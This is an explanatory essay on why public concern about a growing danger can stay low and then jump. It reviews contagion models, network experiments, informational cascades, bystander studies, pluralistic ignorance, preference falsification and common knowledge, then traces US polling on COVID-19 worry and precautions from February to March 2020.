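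When people need more than one concerned contact before they react, a long-range tie may not spread concern. For example, suppose people stand in a circle, each connected to the two nearest people on either side, and each reacts only once two contacts are concerned. If two people standing side by side are concerned, the next person along knows both of them and reacts, and concern travels round the circle. Adding a tie to someone on the far side would let a rumour start spreading there too, but not a demanding change of behaviour, because the person at the other end would have only one concerned contact.

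If people need two concerned contacts to become concerned themselves, starting a second outbreak takes three ties, two to one person and one to that person's neighbour. If they need *a* concerned contacts, it takes *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, so needing three contacts means six ties. Ties formed at random rarely make this pattern. If they also replace local ties, as when people move away and lose touch with their neighbours, they can stop concern from spreading round the circle.

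Centola and Macy tested the argument by simulating 40,000 people on a grid with eight contacts each, and replacing some of the local ties with random ones. When people needed two concerned contacts, a moderate number of random ties sped up the spread. Once about 10% of ties were random, though, the spread went from nearly always reaching everyone to nearly always failing. When people needed three contacts, this change came at about 3%. Every attempt reached either at least 99% of people or less than 1%.

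They also distinguish two kinds of threshold, and the difference affects Watts's upper limit. If a person reacts only when a certain share of their contacts have reacted, each calm contact makes a reaction less likely. Calm contacts don't matter if the threshold is a certain number of people, and knowing more people can then only make a reaction more likely. Someone might decide that a disease is serious after two friends fall ill, however many others are healthy. Whether they expect to be embarrassed wearing a mask at work probably depends more on the share of colleagues who wear one.

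The case against long-range ties is weaker if people sometimes react to a single contact. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long-range ties speed up the spread when behaviour is random in this way. Centola and Macy had also tried random behaviour, and their result still held. But people in their model could drop the new behaviour again, which makes nearby support more valuable. That assumption seems more realistic for a precaution that people keep reconsidering, such as staying away from restaurants, than for an irreversible step, such as cancelling a trip.

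Clustered groups also do not have to be local. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that on sites such as Facebook, many overlapping ties can connect people who live far apart.

### What happened in experiments

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, compared the two kinds of network directly. Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies", with the same number for everyone in a network. Some networks were clustered, meaning that a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too. In the others, the links were random. Centola then had one person in each network invite their buddies to register for a health forum open only to participants. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email.

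Across six pairs of networks, an average of 54% of people registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. The behaviour also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email had a smaller effect. People who registered after more emails were also more committed. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

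The experiment assigned participants to networks at random, so the difference can't be due to similar people choosing each other as friends. Additional sources made registration more likely but weren't essential, so the behaviour was not a strict complex contagion. Each network started with a single adopter, which means the first people to follow must have registered after only one email. Registering was easy and free. Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for health behaviour that is expensive, time-consuming or uncomfortable, but the experiment did not test this.

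Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, asked how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established habit. They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

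In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31%, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this setting was probably between those figures.

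The experiment by Centola and colleagues is better evidence that sharp tipping points exist than that a society becomes alarmed once a quarter of its members are. They say that 25% is not a universal value, and their model gives a lower one if people remember fewer past interactions. Every member could also meet every other, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks in which people see only their own contacts. And members had no reason to prefer one name except to match their partners, whereas someone who takes precautions against a disease benefits even if nobody else does. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* (2018) notes that members of a minority cannot tell when they are just short of a tipping point.

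The experiment in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) comes closer to the case of a slowly growing danger. It used no confederates, and people's own reasons to change grew stronger over time. The 1,020 participants formed 54 "societies", most with 20 members, who repeatedly met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue. In each period, some people's rewards switched in favour of green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched to green. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the society who chose the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

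Let *b* be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* the maximum penalty. The society reaches its tipping threshold when enough people have switched that others gain by following, even if they expect to have no influence on anyone else. The formula is

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The threshold is 30% of the society if the gain is 40% of the maximum penalty, and 43% if the gain is 14% of the maximum penalty. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would change when the threshold was below about 35% and mostly would not when it was higher, because too few people would be willing to go first. Their model correctly predicted for 96% of the societies whether the norm would change.

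The penalty for switching early was enough to keep some societies on blue. Their members had not misjudged what others wanted, because everyone knew how fast preferences were shifting. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, which kept the harmful norm in place. The first people to switch tended to be more willing to take risks and more averse to conformity. In an epidemic, such penalties should matter most for precautions that others can see and disapprove of, such as refusing to shake hands. They don't apply to someone who quietly buys extra food.

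### How much spreads from friend to friend?

The experiments show that people can influence each other, but they exclude newspapers, television and celebrities. Outside the laboratory, a million people may hear of a danger from the same source on the same evening. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied how much of the spread of popular content on Twitter came from a single source and how much came from people passing it on to each other. They followed about a billion separate introductions of news stories, videos, images and petitions between July 2011 and June 2012. For each, they built a tree linking every user who posted the item to the account they had most likely got it from.

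They then calculated the average distance between all pairs of people in the tree, a measure they call structural virality. If 100 people repost an item directly from one account, almost every pair is two steps apart, and the score is 1.98. If the item instead passes from one person to the next through a chain of 101 people, the score is 34.

Most items did not spread. Every ten introductions led to three reposts on average, and only about one item in 4,000 reached 100 people. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had already found very similar patterns in seven online settings, including networked games.

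Some popular items spread almost entirely from one account and others through many generations of reposts, but large broadcasts usually dominated. Images and videos with 10,000 or more reposts had a median structural virality score below 3, close to a pure broadcast. Popular petitions scored between 7 and 8, which means they spread more from person to person, perhaps because fewer large accounts share petitions. An item's size was only weakly related, if at all, to its structural virality. The correlation was about 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and roughly zero for images and videos.

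The study gives another reason not to infer social influence from timing alone. In the sample Goel and colleagues plotted, the item closest to a pure broadcast and the one that spread most from person to person had growth curves of almost the same shape.

These findings concern attention on one platform more than a decade ago. Reposting a video takes almost no effort and does not show that anyone's belief or behaviour has changed. The method also credits each post to a single earlier one, usually the most recent by an account the user followed. If someone posted a story only after three friends had done so, the tree would show only one of those friends, so the method could not reveal a complex contagion.

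A broadcaster can tell everyone about a danger but may still be only one source for people who need several. Centola and Macy modelled a network in which one person in eight could persuade their contacts to adopt a behaviour without anyone else's help, and reduced everyone else's influence to keep the average the same. Behaviour that required effort or sacrifice still needed clustered ties to spread beyond those contacts.

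Broadcasts can, however, give a cascade a much larger start than in Watts's model, which begins with one person, or a tiny fraction of people, reacting. A televised warning may alarm several per cent of the population at once, so that many people immediately have two or three concerned contacts. Wiedermann and colleagues simulated a population in which 56% were willing in principle to act, and most of those waited until more than 20% of their contacts had done so. When fewer than about 5% of the population acted unconditionally, hardly anyone joined them. Above that level, nearly all the willing people did. When people waited for half their contacts instead, no large cascade occurred unless everyone was willing to act.

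A single news report could thus persuade a small minority directly, and friends and colleagues could then persuade most of the others. A researcher would see concern rise right after the report, as it would in a common shock, even though most people had reacted to someone they knew.

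## Why do people stay calm or silent while the evidence builds up?

Threshold models assume that people wait for others, but don't explain why. Someone who reacts only after a fifth of their friends have reacted may take their friends' calm as evidence that the danger is small. They may already be alarmed, but afraid of looking foolish or disloyal. Or they may want to act only alongside others, and not know whether the others are ready. These reasons can all produce the same threshold, but ending the calm takes a different kind of event in each case.

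### Copying neighbours who know no more than you

In an informational cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. In an availability cascade, by contrast, a claim seems more plausible because people hear it more often. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how informational cascades form. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behaviour the same year.

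Suppose the tap water on a street starts to taste odd. It is equally likely to be contaminated or safe, and boiling it is worth the trouble only if contamination is more likely than not. Each household has a test that is right two times in three. They decide whether to boil in order of house number. Each can see whether the earlier households boil, but not what their tests showed. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a household tosses a coin.

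Number 1 follows its test, so its behaviour reveals the result. If number 2 gets the same result, it does the same as number 1. If it gets the opposite result, the two tests cancel out and number 2 tosses a coin.

Suppose numbers 1 and 2 both drink from the tap, and number 3's test shows contamination. Number 3 can work out how strongly its neighbours' behaviour points to safe water. If the water is safe, number 1 drinks it with probability 2/3. Number 2 then drinks it if its test shows safe water (2/3), or if its test shows contamination but the coin toss favours drinking (1/6), for a total probability of 5/6. The chance that both drink is therefore 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. If the water is contaminated, the same reasoning gives 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

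The neighbours' behaviour therefore favours safety by 5 to 2, while number 3's own test favours contamination by 2 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 4 in favour of safety. Number 3 puts the chance of contamination at 44% and drinks the water despite its own test result.

The household at number 4 knows that number 3 would have drunk the water whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from number 3's choice and faces the same odds as number 3 did. The same is true of every household after it. If the water is contaminated, about two thirds of the tests in the street show this, but nobody acts on them.

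When the water is contaminated, the street eventually settles on the wrong answer about 29% of the time. The first two households both boil the water with probability 5/9, both drink it unboiled with probability 2/9, and split with probability 2/9. If they split, the evidence cancels out and the next two households start afresh, so the chance of a wrong answer is 2/9 divided by 7/9. A household that ignored its neighbours and trusted its own test would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the others barely helps. If 101 households had pinned their test results to their doors instead, the majority result would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

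A single public fact can break the cascade. Suppose the council publishes one more test, no more accurate than a household's, and it shows contamination. The odds in favour of safety fall from 5 to 2 to 5 to 4, so each household's decision depends on its own test again. If the next two households' tests also show contamination, both boil their water, and everyone after them does the same whatever their own tests show. Three weak tests, two of them private, can therefore be enough to get the whole street boiling its water when nobody did before.

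People who join an informational cascade by copying others add no evidence, so a large cascade has no more evidence behind it than a small one. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on peer pressure or punishment is different, because it grows stronger as more people conform. They also argue that cascades explain why societies are so often close to a tipping point. People stop using their own information as soon as the evidence from others slightly outweighs it, so the evidence behind a cascade is never much stronger than one person's own information.

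However, public information released before anyone has decided can change what the first people do and make their behaviour less informative to those who follow. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore doubt that health authorities should always rush to publish weak evidence. Repeated releases do help in the long run. In the researchers' example, where private signals are right three times in four, 81% of cascades settle on the correct answer without public information. One release per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%.

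The model depends on people seeing what others do but not why. If the neighbours talked about their test results, contrary evidence would accumulate and eventually change how people on the street behave. The model also depends on people having only a few options, such as taking a precaution or not. When they can choose how much of a precaution to take, their behaviour reveals more about what they know, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Lee showing that groups then generally reach the right answer.

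The model also fits a growing danger less well, because the evidence usually improves as the danger grows. In the street example, a later household would go back to trusting its own test if the test were right more than about 71% of the time. Informational cascades therefore explain calm in the early weeks of a threat, when private evidence is weak, better than they explain calm that continues after the signs have become clear.

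### Reading calm in other people's faces

In the water example, at least the first household based its choice on evidence. People can also calm each other when nobody has any evidence of safety. If something odd happens in a waiting room, each person may try to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces.

Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in 1968 by filling a small room with smoke while participants completed a questionnaire. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, white smoke began coming through a wall vent after a few minutes and gradually thickened. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. Some participants were alone, and some were in groups of three. Others sat with two confederates of the experimenters who, as Macmillan's social psychology textbook recounts, glanced up at the smoke and went back to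 their questionnaires.

| Who was in the room | How often the smoke was reported |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% of participants |
| One participant and two passive confederates | 10% of participants |
| Three participants | In 3 of 8 groups, by at least one person |

At least one person reported the smoke in 38% of the three-person groups. If each member had been as likely to report it as someone alone, the figure would have been 98%. Many of those who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it was harmless, perhaps steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Other people's behaviour had made the risk seem smaller to them, and by their own account they were not hiding their alarm.

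Another explanation is that each person left it to someone else to report the smoke. Latané and Darley called this diffusion of responsibility. They had found it in a companion experiment in which participants heard someone apparently having a seizure. According to Macmillan, everyone who believed they were the only listener got up to help, 85% of them within a minute. When participants believed that four others were listening, only 31% had tried to help by the time the seizure ended. They could not see the other listeners, so calm faces cannot explain the result. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* notes that Latané and Darley thought both processes could operate in a group. The smoke experiment does not fully separate them, although diffusion of responsibility alone does not explain why people would persuade themselves that the smoke was steam.

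Later research has confirmed part of this picture and revised the rest. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined decades of experiments and found that people are on average less likely to help when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because these are easier to recognise. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. Both findings can be true, because a larger crowd contains more people who might help, even if each of them is less likely to.

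This suggests that other people's calm affects public concern about a risk most while the warning signs are ambiguous, and less once the danger is obvious. It also suggests that one visible reaction could have a large effect. If someone in the waiting room gets up and says there is a fire, the others lose their reason for thinking the smoke is harmless, even though they have learned nothing new about the smoke itself.

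### Worried in private, calm in public

People who believe a danger is serious may still keep quiet because they think nobody agrees with them. Pluralistic ignorance means that most people privately hold a view but wrongly think most others do not. The psychologist Floyd Allport described a similar idea in 1924, and Richard Schanck introduced the term in a 1932 study of a small community.

Climate change is a well-measured case. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported each of several major climate policies, but the average guess at this support was 37 to 43%. Between 80% and 90% underestimated how many others supported the policies or were concerned about climate change. People's tendency to guess percentages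 near the middle of the scale can't alone explain this, because it would not put the average guess below 50% when the true figure is well above it.

Pluralistic ignorance does not require much fear, since it occurs over renewable energy in the United States, where people don't risk prison for supporting it. In an interview with Princeton University (2022), Sparkman said it can also discourage people who support a policy but think that others don't, because they may conclude that there is little they can do in a democracy. People also tend to conform to what they think others believe, so underestimating support for a policy can reduce actual support.

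The gap between people's concern about the climate and their neighbours' guesses is smaller than it looks if some people tell pollsters they are more concerned than they are. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* reports on list experiments in Germany and the United States. Respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Half of them see an additional, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. Such exaggeration would have to be very common, though, to close a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

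Pluralistic ignorance is harder to escape when speaking out is risky. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one you hold in private. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used this idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. People who dislike the government can escape the discomfort of pretending by saying so, but they then lose the rewards of siding with it and risk punishment. This risk falls as the opposition grows.

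In Kuran's model, each person's private position *x* runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and *S* is the share of people they expect to support the opposition in public. Kuran leaves the exact shape of the rewards open. In the simplest version, the reward for siding with a group is *R* times its share of the population, and the reward for honesty is *N* times how closely the person's public position matches their private one. The person then sides with the opposition if

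*RS* + *Nx* > *R*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*),

which rearranges to

*S* > 1/2 − (*N*/2*R*)(2*x* − 1).

The right-hand side is the person's threshold. If reputation counts for twice as much as honesty (*R* = 2*N*), someone entirely opposed to the government speaks out once they expect more than 25% of people to do the same. The threshold is 50% for someone without a preference and 75% for a committed supporter of the government. Kuran stresses that this fits Iran, where some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after he had fallen.

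Everyone in a country could therefore support the government in public while entirely opposing it in private, as long as nobody expects 25% to speak out. A demonstration that raised this expectation to 26% would be enough to make everyone oppose the government openly, without changing anyone's private opinion. Weaker penalties for speaking out would also make this shift easier. If reputation counted for only a quarter more than honesty (*R* = 1.25*N*), the threshold of the most determined opponents would fall from 25% to 10%.

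Kuran documents how badly informed people were before earlier revolutions. Speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would not live to see the revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA described Iran in a study as an island of stability. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from France, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

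Kuran's article appeared in April 1989. By the end of that year, communist governments had collapsed across Eastern Europe, and Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the theory to their collapse. East Europeans had hidden their opposition so well that they misled each other as well as their rulers and foreign observers. The governments helped keep that opposition hidden. Every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers not to show it to anyone outside their work, even friends.

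According to Gimelstein's summary of the article (2013), Kuran believes that glasnost, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, allowed people to express far more discontent, which made it easier for others to join in. Successful protests in one country encouraged people in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before. When officials made concessions, protesters asked for more.

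In 1953, the East German government put down a revolt of half a million people by force. Lohmann (1997) notes in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 25 September 1989, when people in Leipzig began to march every Monday. More than 300,000 took part on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. In Czechoslovakia, the police arrested the playwright and dissident Václav Havel on 27 October, and two months later a parliament left over from the old regime unanimously elected him president. Some of those votes were probably preference falsification in the other direction, since Kuran expects supporters of a fallen government to pretend to welcome its successor.

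This pretence also helps explain why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Former supporters of the regime say they opposed it all along, and real opponents can finally tell their stories. Historians then have plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could see at the time.

The theory is hard to test for the same reason, because researchers seldom have reliable records of what people privately thought before the change. Surveys taken later are a poor substitute. Lohmann criticises a study that asked 1,300 people in Leipzig about the events of 1989 a year afterwards, when they already knew that the protests had succeeded. Her own rival explanation, published in 1994, is that the size of each demonstration gave people information about the regime. Kuran argues that a large crowd shows people it is safer to say what they already think, whereas in Lohmann's explanation it can change what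 they think. The rising attendance in Leipzig is consistent with both.

People who worry about an epidemic or a new technology usually risk ridicule, not prison. Preference falsification, like the penalties in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, should matter most for what other people can see, such as raising the subject at work or asking to cancel a meeting.

### When everybody knows, but nobody knows that the others know

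Some precautions only make sense if others take them too. One parent who wants to close a school can achieve little, and one employee who refuses to enter an unsafe building may lose their job. Before they act, such people need to know that others are concerned and that those others expect enough support to act.

Suppose four teachers think that the cracks in their school's roof are dangerous. Each will refuse to work only if sure that at least two of the others will refuse too. A colleague tells each of them in a private note that all four are willing to refuse on these terms, but doesn't mention the other notes. One of the teachers, Fatima, now knows that enough people are willing, but she doesn't know whether the others know it. A teacher without a note could not be sure of any support and would go to work, so Fatima cannot rely on the others to refuse. The other three reason the same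 way, so they all go to work.

If the colleague reads the note aloud in the staff room, each teacher can see that the others have heard it too, so it becomes safe for all four to refuse, even though nobody has learned anything new about the roof or about who is willing to refuse.

Telling each teacher privately that the others had also received a note might not have been enough. Suppose each teacher believed that only their own note included this information. Fatima would know that the others had heard about the general willingness, but she would think that each of them believed they were the only one who knew, so she would expect them to go to work. Common knowledge removes this doubt at every level, because everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

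Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argues that an important function of ceremonies and rallies is to show people that others know what they know. *From weddings to football the value of communal activities*, an article about the book, includes an inauguration among its examples. Everyone watching already knows who the new president is, but the ceremony lets them see that everyone else knows too. A fire alarm can likewise show people who have already smelled smoke that others are aware of the danger.

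*Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) gives other examples. People who sit in a circle facing inwards can see each other paying attention, which makes it easier to agree. Companies tend to use popular, expensive television programmes to advertise products that people want because others have them. Each viewer of such a programme knows that many others are watching. These patterns fit the argument but are weak evidence for it, since companies and organisers may have other reasons for choosing a large audience.

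An experiment in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* gives better evidence. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a profit that could be higher, but only if the partner made the same choice. Some pairs heard the possible payoffs over a loudspeaker. In other pairs, a messenger told both partners, or each partner found out separately. More people took the risk of working together after the loudspeaker announcement, although the payoffs were the same.

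Outside the laboratory, public events nearly always change something besides common knowledge. A Rationale magazine review of psychologist Steven Pinker's book on common knowledge gives the example of no-smoking signs in public places. After the signs went up, non-smokers who had kept quiet to avoid a scene began to object, and smokers gave way, although the police probably never arrested anyone. Everyone could see the signs and knew that everyone else could too. But the signs also announced a new rule, which gave non-smokers a better argument, so common knowledge may explain only part of the change.

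Common knowledge also affects how easily a gap in thresholds can stop a cascade. In Granovetter's altered crowd, one person rioted alone because two others each wanted to see two rioters before joining. If those two had spoken beforehand, they could have joined together. Each would then have had two companions, and the riot would have spread to all 100 people. In a related model, Chwe lets people tell their contacts their thresholds before anyone acts. He finds that Granovetter's conclusion about the importance of the first few people depends heavily on assuming that communication runs only one way. In this model, close-knit groups help most when thresholds are low, because a few friends who all know each other can be sure of each other's support. When thresholds are high, acquaintances in different circles are more useful, because no single group of friends is large enough.

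### What kind of event would end the calm?

These mechanisms differ in what people privately believe before the jump, and so in what it would take to start one.

| Reason for calm or silence | Private beliefs before the jump | What could start a jump |
|---|---|---|
| People copy earlier choices | Mostly calm, though many have evidence of danger that they discount | New public evidence, even if it is weak |
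| People read calm in others' faces | Mostly calm, because they have explained the warning signs away | Someone visibly reacting |
| People are afraid to speak | Many are worried but think that few others are | Permission to speak, through lower penalties or a show of numbers |
| People cannot be sure of joint action | Many are worried and may know that others are too | A public event, even if it contains no news |

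If people are afraid to speak, a confidential poll would reveal their hidden concern, and publishing the results might be enough to start a jump in public concern. In an informational cascade, where people stay calm because others seem calm, most would report being calm, and publishing that result would add nothing to what people could already see. Also asking people what evidence they had come across, and publishing their answers, could break the cascade by pooling what everyone knew.

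Researchers could rarely tell these explanations apart from timing alone, because one announcement can fit all four. When a government closes the schools, people may conclude that officials know something alarming. They also see a respected institution react, gain an acceptable reason to stay at home, and know that everyone else has heard the same news. If concern jumps the next day, a researcher trying to work out why would need earlier surveys that asked people how worried they were and how worried they thought others were.

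## What did people think and do about COVID-19 between January and March 2020?

In early February 2020, more than five weeks before states began closing schools, American pollsters began asking people how worried they were about COVID-19. Their surveys show that concern rose in stages. Mild worry had spread widely by early March, but many people did not start avoiding shops, restaurants and friends until mid-March.

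### February: widespread awareness, few precautions

The first reports of the disease came from Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency, the sixth in its history, and the US government declared a national public health emergency the next day. By 25 February the United States had 35 confirmed cases and no confirmed deaths.

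Most Americans knew about the virus by mid-February 2020. In a poll that KFF, a health policy research organisation, ran from 13 to 18 February, 87% knew of cases in the United States, and 56% had heard or read "a lot" about the outbreak (Muñana, Hamel and colleagues, 2020, *The Public’s Awareness Of and Concerns About Coronavirus*). Of those polled, 55% were very or somewhat concerned about a widespread American outbreak, and 43% were concerned that they or a family member would fall ill. But only 13% had cancelled or changed travel plans, and 9% had bought or worn a mask. Seven in ten thought the government was doing enough.

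KFF asked about only those two precautions, so the poll probably understates how many people had taken any precaution. YouGov put the share of people avoiding crowded places that month at 27%.

Online searches for "coronavirus" nevertheless fell during most of the same period. People who had already heard a lot about it may have had less reason to look it up.

In a Gallup telephone poll from 3 to 16 February, 36% of adults were very or somewhat worried that they or a family member would be exposed to the virus. In 2003, 37% had been worried about SARS, a related disease. *Risk Perceptions and Health Behaviors as COVID-19 Emerged in the United States* (Garfin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2021) cites an online survey of 718 adults in February. Most of them saw little risk, although they already knew the official advice on avoiding infection.

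Some groups were already more concerned than the country as a whole. In Gallup's February poll, 49% of nonwhite adults were worried, compared with 29% of white adults. Worry was also more common among people in households earning less than $40,000 a year (43%) than among those in households earning $100,000 or more (25%). In KFF's poll, 60% of people in fair or poor health were concerned about illness in the family, compared with 39% of people in better health.

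People aged 65 and over were the most concerned age group in KFF's poll, at 54%, but the least worried in Gallup's, at 30%. KFF asked about getting sick and Gallup asked about being exposed, so the results may differ because older people thought infection was unlikely but dangerous. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because the samples of each age group were small. One February poll is therefore weak evidence about which groups became concerned first.

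### Late February and early March: worry spreads

The American stock market fell sharply on 24 February. The next day the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, warned Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities and to prepare for disruption. On 29 February officials reported the first American deaths.

When Gallup repeated its question between 2 and 13 March, 60% were worried, up from 36% in February. Gallup had changed the wording slightly, adding "and other parts of the world" to the question's opening mention of recent deaths in Asia. The extra words could have made some people more worried, but they can't explain similar rises in other polls. In polls by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the share who were at least somewhat worried about infection rose from 45% in February to 66%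 in mid-March, according to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication. Marist, another pollster, found a rise from 44% to 70% in the share concerned about the virus spreading to their own community, according to a Gallup review of the polling.

This rise is hard to date more precisely because KFF finished its February interviews on the 18th and Gallup did not start again until 2 March. The stock market fall, the CDC's warning and the first deaths all came between those dates. Worry could have risen steadily over the two weeks or jumped after any one of these events, and the poll results would look the same either way.

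Gallup's March telephone poll ran from 2 to 13 March, so it also includes some interviews from the dramatic days described below. But most of the rise had probably happened before then. A Gallup web survey that began on 13 March found 62% worried in its first days, hardly more than in the telephone poll. If the events of those days had caused most of the rise, the web survey should have found much more worry.

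The rise was also much steeper in some groups than in others.

| Very or somewhat worried about exposure | 3–16 February | 2–13 March | 30 March–2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 60% | 74% |
| Democrats | 26% | 73% | 84% |
| Independents | 44% | 64% | 75% |
| Republicans | 30% | 42% | 64% |
| White adults | 29% | 54% | 74% |
| Nonwhite adults | 49% | 70% | 73% |

The first two columns come from Gallup's telephone polls and the last from its web survey. Democrats went from slightly less worried than Republicans to far more worried within about four weeks. Republicans' level of worry changed more between early March and early April than it had in the month before. The 20-point gap between white and nonwhite adults in February had disappeared by April. The national figure averages groups whose worry rose at different times, so it makes the change look more gradual than it was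 among Democrats.

The share of Democrats who were confident that the government could handle an outbreak fell from 75% to 43% over the same four weeks, while the share of Republicans stayed at about 85%.

Americans were less afraid of COVID-19 in early March 2020 than people in some other countries. *An analysis of global public opinion on COVID-19*, by the polling firm GQR, describes a YouGov survey of ten countries and territories dated 1 March. In the United States, 33% were very or somewhat scared of catching the virus, and 8% were very scared. In Indonesia, the figures were 81% and 47%, even though the country announced its first confirmed cases only the next day. GQR notes that fear varied widely and did not necessarily reflect infection rates. Because this is a single survey, it does not show whether Indonesians' fear had risen suddenly or slowly.

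### 10 to 16 March: the week when behaviour began to change

On 11 March the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, President Trump announced a ban on travel from Europe, and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. On 13 March Trump declared a national emergency, the travel ban took effect at midnight, and several states announced school closures and bans on large gatherings. On 15 March the CDC advised against gatherings of 50 or more people, and the next day Trump lowered the number to ten.

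Several large surveys were under way during this period. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Sees Multiple Threats From the Coronavirus* (2020) covers 8,914 adults who responded between 10 and 16 March. Pew asked whether the outbreak was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to each of five things. The table shows the share who answered "major threat", by when they responded.

| Major threat to | 10–11 March | 12–13 March | 14–16 March |
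|---|---|---|---|
| The US economy | 65% | 72% | 77% |
| The health of the US population | 42% | 50% | 55% |
| Daily life in the respondent's community | 29% | 39% | 46% |
| The respondent's finances | 29% | 37% | 40% |
| The respondent's own health | 24% | 30% | 29% |

The perceived threat to daily life rose the most, by 17 points in less than a week, perhaps because people could see schools and venues closing. The perceived threat to people's own health rose the least, and stopped rising after 13 March. Sixty-two percent thought the news media had exaggerated the risks.

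Behaviour changed faster than these beliefs. *Relationships Between Initial COVID-19 Risk Perceptions and Protective Health Behaviors* (Bruine de Bruin and Bennett, 2020) analysed answers from 6,684 members of the Understanding America Study, an internet panel run by the University of Southern California. Half answered between 10 and 12 March, and the other half between 13 and 31 March.

| | Answered 10–12 March | Answered 13–31 March |
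|---|---|---|
| Washed or sanitised hands several times a day | 86% | 93% |
| Avoided public spaces, gatherings or crowds | 43% | 71% |
| Avoided people who might be at high risk | 46% | 71% |
| Cancelled or postponed air travel | 24% | 49% |
| Average perceived chance of infection within three months | 17.8% | 24.8% |
| Average perceived chance of dying if infected | 15.3% | 15.1% |

People who thought they were more likely to catch the virus took more precautions in both periods, but the date made a bigger difference. Among respondents before 13 March, 49% of those who saw the highest risk of infection had avoided crowds. Among later respondents, 58% of those who saw the lowest risk (1% or less) had done so. Many people must therefore have changed their behaviour for reasons other than thinking they were more likely to be infected.

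Ciancio and colleagues studied the first week of the same survey, so their results are not independent confirmation, but they tracked the change day by day. Known American cases rose from 959 to 4,632 between 10 and 16 March, or about 2.3 doublings. They estimated that with each doubling, the share of people distancing themselves from others rose by 14.3 percentage points. Together with their estimate for perceived infection risk, described earlier, this implies that over the six days distancing rose by about 32 points and the average perceived chance of infection by about 9 points. These estimates describe how fast each measure moved, but can't separate the effect of case numbers from that of the closures and news reports of the same week.

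These comparisons all share a weakness, because different people answered on different days. People who complete a survey on the first day may follow the news more closely, or have more free time, than people who wait until the weekend. Bruine de Bruin and Bennett adjusted for age, sex, race, income, education, perceived risk and whether people lived in one of the worst-hit states. Later respondents still had 3.3 times the odds of avoiding crowds compared with earlier respondents, but the adjustment can't remove differences that the survey didn't measure.

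Wise and colleagues avoided the problem by surveying 502 people on 11 March and 375 of them again about five days later. These 375 people's estimates of their own chance of infection had risen, so at least part of the change in the other surveys was probably real. But the sample is a poor guide to the national level of concern. The participants had signed up to a website that pays people to take part in research, their median age was 30, and most were students. Across all the days of the survey, they put their own chance of infection at 43% on average, about twice the figure in the Understanding America Study that week.

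Opinion about official measures also changed within days. HuffPost reports two polls, one from Tuesday to Thursday of that week and the other from Friday to Sunday. Between the two, support for cancelling large events rose from 61% to 72%, and the share who said the virus had affected them personally rose from 12% to 22%.

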